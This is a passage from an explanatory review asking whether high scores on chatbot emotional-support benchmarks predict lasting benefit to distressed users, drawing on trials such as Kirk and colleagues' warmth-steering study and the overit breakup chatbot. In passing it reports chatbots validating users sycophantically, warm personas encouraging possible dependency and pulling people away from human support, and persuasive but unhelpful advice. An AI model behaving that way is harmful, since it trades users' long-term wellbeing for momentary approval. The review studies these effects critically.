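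This differs from DistressBench, where nearly all the models avoided harm and differed more in what they did to help, probably because harm means different things in the two benchmarks. In DistressBench it is mostly content that no clinician would accept in a crisis. ImpactBench covers many more areas of life, including privacy, work and learning. Its models did worst at avoiding behaviour that undermines people's learning, succeeding only 16.3% of the time, while emotional support was one of their strengths. The 38.6-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much models differ in the harm they do to distressed people.

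Clinicians who work on safety tests mostly accept that support involves more than safety. Bentley's team warns against using VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification, and Rein and colleagues built DistressBench because they thought tests of refusal left out the care a person needs. People are more likely to confuse safety with support later, when a developer advertises a safety score and a reader takes it to mean that the chatbot helps.

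## Whether high scores predict benefit

When a developer announces that its chatbot came first on a support benchmark, people will naturally assume that the chatbot does its users good. For that to follow, four things have to be true:

1. The score reflects what the chatbot's replies actually do.
2. Replies of that kind make seekers feel supported.
3. Feeling supported brings relief.
4. Relief leads to lasting benefit, such as less anxiety a month later or a problem that the seeker has finally dealt with.

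All four are plausible, but researchers usually test them separately, and several plausible steps can add up to very little.

### Why four plausible steps may not be enough

Suppose a benchmark measures replies perfectly, so nothing goes wrong at the first step. Suppose also that the quality of a reply has a correlation of 0.5 with how supported the seeker feels, that felt support has a correlation of 0.4 with relief, and that relief has a correlation of 0.3 with well-being a month later. These figures are invented, but many psychologists would be pleased to find any one of them. If each step affects only the next, the correlation between the score and later well-being is the product:

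1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

The score then accounts for about 0.4% of the differences in how people are doing a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a weak relationship at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers would need about

(2.8 / 0.06)² ≈ 2,200 people

The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detecting the relationship. A study of 200 people would miss the relationship about 87% of the time.

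The correlation between score and benefit could be higher than 0.06 if support also helps in ways this chain leaves out. For example, a supporter who explains how to challenge an eviction notice may do a tenant a lot of good without making them feel especially supported. The correlation could also be lower, or even negative. If A has a correlation of 0.5 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.4 with C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.59 to 0.99. People who feel supported may generally do better, but a reply that makes a seeker feel supported by agreeing that her friend is spiteful may lead her to lose that friend. To establish that a score predicts benefit, researchers therefore have to measure both in the same study rather than confirm each step in a different one.

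A correlation of 0.06 could still matter. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that even a small effect on well-being adds up when millions of people talk to chatbots every day. Small harms add up too, so it matters whether a benchmark selects for benefit or harm.

### From a good score to feeling heard

Some of the best evidence that higher-scoring replies make people feel supported comes from research on online harassment. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) collected 3,652 replies to people who had received an abusive comment, such as "You're an idiot". Members of the public, mental health professionals and four language models wrote the replies, and GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 7 on three qualities. The researchers then asked 431 other people to imagine receiving one of the comments and to rate three replies, one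 each from the public, a professional and GPT-4o, on similar 7-point scales.

| Quality | GPT-4o's scores: models vs professionals | Readers' ratings: GPT-4o vs professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the person's perspective | 5.86 vs 2.64 | 4.95 vs 4.23 |
| Validating their emotions | 5.92 vs 2.44 | 5.25 vs 4.07 |
| Suggesting action | 6.82 vs 2.74 | 5.22 vs 3.61 |

Both the LLM judge and the human readers rated the models' replies above the professionals', but the gaps in the judge's scores were 2.5 to 4.5 times as large. The contrast is even greater in Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations and is usually considered large at 0.8. It was above 4 for the judge and between 0.5 and 1.0 for the readers. The judge, GPT-4o, may have favoured its own style, since it had written some of the replies it scored. A developer who saw only the judge's scores would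 expect a much bigger improvement than readers noticed.

Readers also felt more heard by GPT-4o than by the professionals (d = 0.82) or the public (d = 0.66), and more able to cope. The results were similar among the 239 readers who had experienced online harassment. But all the readers were imagining the situation, and nobody followed up with them later.

Feeling able to cope is also different from coping well. The public's advice was mostly to avoid the harasser, for example by ignoring or blocking them, while the models' advice was more often to take action, such as reporting the harasser, confronting them or seeking support. Advice to confront a stranger might make someone feel braver at first but later bring them more abuse.

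Some scores may accurately measure the wrong thing. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used an AI companion for 14 days. Across 1,093 sessions, the companion estimated the users' emotions, and the researchers compared its estimates with the users' own ratings. How understood people felt had little to do with the accuracy of the estimates. In interviews, they said they felt understood when the companion explored their situation and acknowledged their feelings. The sample is tiny, but the result raises doubts about benchmarks such as AttuneBench, which reward a model for correctly predicting what someone feels.

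How supported people feel also depends on whether they wanted to talk to a machine. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned people to a five-minute chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Among the 944 people in the analysis, those who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation clearly better than people who talked to a human did. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI mostly rated the conversation about the same as people who talked to a human did.

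An LLM judge rated the AI's replies almost equally empathetic for people who wanted AI support and people who didn't, so a benchmark would have scored both sets of replies the same. Studies that recruit only people keen on AI support will therefore tend to find that high-scoring replies make people feel supported, but that result may not apply to someone who turns to a chatbot because nobody else is awake.

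### Feeling understood for a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether feeling understood does lasting good, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model, to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and focused on building a relationship. The warmer versions joked, showed simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, and participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal topics, and others UK politics.

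| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher |
| Mood straight after a conversation | 2.5 points higher |
| Helpfulness | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Emotional health after a month (depression, anxiety and well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations (margin of error −0.05 to 0.05) |
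| Social health after a month (loneliness and social connection) | 0.04 standard deviations higher (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People felt more understood and slightly happier, but a month later they were no better off. The margins of error are narrow enough to make any sizeable benefit unlikely, even though small trials often miss real effects.

People also found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Most benchmarks judge a single conversation or reply, so they probably test a warm system when it is most appealing.

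About 23% of people still came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that giving 23 people a warmer version instead of a colder one would lead one more of them to show this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11.

This trial is limited as evidence about emotional support. A chatbot that invents a past and tries to befriend its users is not doing what Rogers or Hill recommended, and a good supporter might make people feel understood in a way that lasts. The participants were also ordinary adults, many of whom presumably had little distress to relieve. Still, the trial compares systems with one another, as a benchmark does, and its result is a reason for caution about using felt understanding as a proxy for benefit.

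People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than a separate group who talked to the AI only once, while the politics group did a little better than that group, though Kirk and colleagues didn't assign people to the single-chat group at random. They suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could spend on something more useful.

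Talking to a chatbot about personal matters may also change where people look for support. Shi, Fang and colleagues analysed a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among the 981 people analysed, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77% (people could choose both). The shift was largest among those assigned personal topics, whose preference for a human fell from 83% to 72%. It was close to zero among those assigned impersonal topics.

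The more often ChatGPT validated people's feelings or expressed empathy, the more likely they were to prefer AI afterwards. Most support benchmarks reward these behaviours. The pattern could arise because people who already like confiding in a chatbot give it more feelings to validate. Shi, Fang and colleagues also measured people's stated preferences, not whom they later talked to. Someone with no one to confide in may welcome the change. But if a system scores well because of behaviour that draws people away from their friends, no rating of the conversation will capture that loss.

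### Advice that people follow

People may follow an AI's practical advice without lasting benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute of 2,302 people from a representative UK sample. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up came two weeks later, and 60% had followed the advice even when the problem was severe and the stakes were high. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting improvement in well-being compared with people who had only had a casual conversation.

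Two weeks may be too short to show a benefit, since someone who takes advice to leave a job could feel worse for months before feeling better. Advice about a rash might also have worked without changing how satisfied the person is with life. Even so, a developer could easily mistake the 75% for a sign of success, because people follow advice they find convincing, and bad advice can be convincing.

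People's opinion of a conversation was also a poor guide to its effects in an experiment unrelated to distress. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how much to donate after talking to an AI, talking to a human or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, and also as more sycophantic, but donations were about the same in all three groups.

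### Trials in which people got better

Chatbots can help people for longer than an evening. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested *overit*, a chatbot that challenges people's beliefs about a breakup. In a conversation of about 20 minutes, it looks for a belief such as "I'll never find love again", asks for the evidence and helps the user consider another explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults either to talk to it or only to fill in questionnaires.

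After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the other group, a large difference (d = 0.70). After about five weeks, the total drops were 9.8 and 7.3 points, a small difference (d = 0.26). The chatbot group had kept its improvement while the other group partly caught up, so the conversation may mainly have helped people recover from heartbreak sooner, which is still worthwhile.

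This result fits Nils and Rimé's argument that people recover when they come to see an event differently. People who reported a sudden insight during the session improved more, and these insights statistically accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. Some users found its directness uncomfortable, so a benchmark that rewarded only comfort might have penalized what helped. But the trial can't show that the challenges were responsible. The comparison group talked to nobody, and any attentive conversation might have worked as well. A third of the participants also dropped out before the one-week follow-up, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been among them.

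Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app in which a chatbot checks how users feel and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. They randomly assigned 486 US students to use it for six weeks or to join a waiting list. The students with the app ended up with more positive feelings (d = 0.33). Their loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging grew. But the app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

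Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. The study's design also leaves unclear what helped. A student who felt less lonely after complimenting a classmate may have been helped more by the classmate than by the chatbot's replies, and a benchmark that scored only those replies would not measure the classmate's effect.

The best-known trial tested Therabot. Menzel and colleagues describe it as the first randomised trial of a fully generative AI therapy chatbot, and report that depression symptoms fell by 39% over four weeks. This percentage is hard to compare with the effect sizes above because it depends on how depressed people were at the start and doesn't show how much the comparison group improved.

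Reviews of trials suggest that the benefits are real but tend to fade. Quan and colleagues describe a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 32 randomised chatbot trials, which found significant short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials followed people for no more than eight weeks, so the absence of long-term effects partly reflects a lack of evidence. A second meta-analysis they cite found that symptoms decreased but overall well-being did not improve significantly. Menzel and colleagues cite a study of 12 single-session digital programmes for depression. Nearly all of them helped immediately, but only two still had an effect after four weeks.

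The most encouraging evidence for benchmark designers also comes from the meta-analysis of 32 trials. Chatbots with empathic responses, personalisation and longer interactions had larger effects, so at least some of the qualities that benchmarks reward are associated with benefit. But the chatbots differed between trials in many other ways. For example, a team that works to make its chatbot empathetic may also choose better exercises, which could explain some of the larger effect.

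The weakest evidence of benefit is for Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) compared users' answers at the start and four weeks later. Most of the researchers list Slingshot AI as an affiliation. Sleep, life satisfaction, relationships and getting out of the house all improved slightly (d = 0.14 to 0.26). There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened without Ash.

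The study also includes only the 1,284 people who answered both surveys. They had used Ash on a median of 19 days out of 28, for a total of 39 hours, although the app may have been open but idle for some of that time. People who quit early because the chats disappointed them are unlikely to be included.

| Study | Who took part | Compared with | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, for four weeks | Colder versions of the same model | No difference in emotional or social health |
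| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults, for one conversation | Casual conversation | No difference in well-being |
| Menzel and colleagues | 254 adults after a breakup, for one conversation | Questionnaires only | Less distress after a week, and slightly less after five |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 US students, for six weeks | Waiting list | More positive feelings and less loneliness, but no change in depression, anxiety or stress |
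| Van Swearingen and colleagues | 1,284 users of Ash, for four weeks | Nobody | Small improvements |

Every study in this table that found a benefit compared a chatbot with no conversation, or had no comparison group. The two trials that compared one conversation with another found no later difference. One explanation is that almost any friendly conversation helps a bit, and it matters little which system provides it. If so, benchmarks rank support systems on differences that hardly affect how people fare.

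The other explanation is that the systems that helped were better suited to the job. *overit* and Flourish each follow a plan based on psychological research, and *overit* works on one specific problem. The two trials that showed no benefit used general-purpose models and mostly recruited people who weren't looking for help. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to compare *overit* with a chatbot that only listens. Menzel and colleagues also recommend this comparison.

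None of these five studies reports choosing its system because it had done well on an emotional support benchmark. Kirk and colleagues needed an open model to alter its internal activity, and the studies of *overit*, Flourish and Ash tested purpose-built systems. Even a very good result for one of these systems wouldn't show that systems with higher benchmark scores help people more.

### Empathy in therapy and coaching

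Research on human therapists gives a better reason to expect that empathy scores predict benefit. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that therapists' empathy has a "moderately strong correlation" with how well their clients do. This finding comes mainly from a 2018 meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues.

A correlation between empathy and improvement means different things depending on who rates the empathy. Clients may rate their therapist as more empathetic because they are recovering. A therapist may also find it easier to be empathetic with someone who is making progress. An outside observer who scores early sessions avoids the first problem, but can't tell whether the client felt understood, which Rogers thought essential. An LLM judge is also an outside observer, so a correlation found with clients' own ratings doesn't necessarily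 apply to its scores.

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) used language models to score transcripts of 1,610 real therapy sessions with 37 clients. They scored the therapist's empathy on EPITOME's three benchmark scales, along with a measure of reflection. They also scored how much clients disclosed and which emotions they expressed.

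After more empathetic responses, clients disclosed slightly more about themselves and expressed slightly more sadness, anxiety and fear, and slightly less enjoyment. Questions that explored the client's experience were followed by similar changes. The largest standardised coefficient for these associations was 0.12.

A client who trusts the therapist may finally talk about something painful, so the result doesn't mean that empathy makes people miserable. Chen, Swartz and colleagues cite research that links expressing emotion in a session with later improvement. EPITOME would reward the therapist for an empathetic response, but a benchmark that tracks mood after every message could penalise the same therapist when the client starts to cry. The transcripts don't show which score better predicts benefit, because the study measured nothing about the clients after their sessions.

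To isolate the effect of empathy, Li and colleagues built three versions of a WhatsApp chatbot that encourages people to be more active. One avoided empathy, one used GPT-4o's ordinary manner and one followed a framework based on how healthcare professionals respond to patients. Each participant used all three in turn over six weeks.

| | No empathy | Ordinary manner | Clinical empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
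| Average daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Usefulness of the advice (out of 5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. But people's intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, grew faster over time with the clinical version than with the version that avoided empathy. Participants often couldn't tell the versions apart, and Li and colleagues suggest that empathy may influence people without their noticing.

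That is possible, but the study is far too small to show it. Of the 33 people who started, only 13 remained in the analysis, and they reported their own step counts. The study could easily have missed a real difference of several hundred steps a day. It is more useful as a model for other experiments, because it changed the chatbot's empathy, kept the rest of the chatbot's design largely the same and measured what people went on to do.

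### A study that could settle it

No published study appears to link a system's rank on an emotional support benchmark to how its users fare weeks later. In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks and one-off preference tests are good at measuring how a reply comes across but provide little information about delayed effects. They attribute this partly to the effort required. A rater can compare two replies in a minute, but finding out whether someone regrets a decision means contacting them again, and by then many other things have happened to them.

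Kirk and colleagues have come closest. They had GPT-4.1 use a rubric to score 100 models on how much they seek a relationship with the user, and placed their own five versions on the same scale. They then randomly assigned people to versions with different scores and followed them for a month. In effect, they tested whether a benchmark score predicts benefit, and found that it predicted how understood people felt but not their later health. Researchers could do the same with a score for emotional support:

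1. They would recruit people who are distressed about something, and ask what they want from the conversation and whether they would rather talk to a human.
2. They would choose at least five systems with clearly different scores, and give them all the same name and appearance.
3. They would randomly assign each person to one system for several weeks. Another group would get something else to do with the time, such as keeping a journal.
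4. They would ask how supported people felt and how their mood changed after each conversation.
5. They would measure depression, anxiety, loneliness and progress with the original problem at the start, after a month and after three months, and would include people who had stopped using the system.

The number of systems matters as much as the number of people. A useless benchmark would put two systems in the right order half the time by luck, three systems one time in six, and five systems one time in 120. The systems would also differ in many ways that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as reply length. Researchers could reduce this problem by using several versions of one model, as Kirk and colleagues did, and changing only the behaviour that earns points.

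The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/d² people in each. A difference of 0.2 takes 400 people per group, and a difference of 0.1 takes 1,600, or 8,000 in total for a trial of five systems. Adjusting for how people were doing at the start would roughly halve these numbers if the earlier and later measurements correlated at 0.7.

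The researchers would have to leave out the worst performers, because it would be wrong to give distressed people a system that is likely to harm them. This would narrow the range of scores and make any relationship between scores and benefit harder to find. A benchmark might then appear useless for choosing between decent systems while still being useful for identifying terrible ones.

Measuring each step in the same people would show where the prediction fails. If people felt no more supported by the higher-scoring systems, the benchmark's designers would need to change what they score. If people felt more supported and more relieved but were no better off after three months, judging empathy more accurately wouldn't help. The benchmark would have to reward something else, perhaps whether the supporter got the seeker to question a belief or call a friend.

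A cheaper first step would be to score conversations from trials that have already finished. Menzel and colleagues have transcripts of people talking to *overit*, along with measurements of their distress a week and a month later. During each conversation, the language model behind *overit* also checked, separately from writing the replies, whether the chatbot had identified and challenged a harmful belief. Researchers could run several benchmarks' judges on the transcripts and test whether any of the scores predict who recovered. People who open up easily may both get better replies and recover faster, so a correlation wouldn't prove that the replies helped. But if a score didn't correlate with recovery, developers would have less reason to spend money on raising it.

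The full trial is expensive but feasible. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for the whole month, and OpenAI has already taken part in a 28-day randomised trial of ChatGPT.
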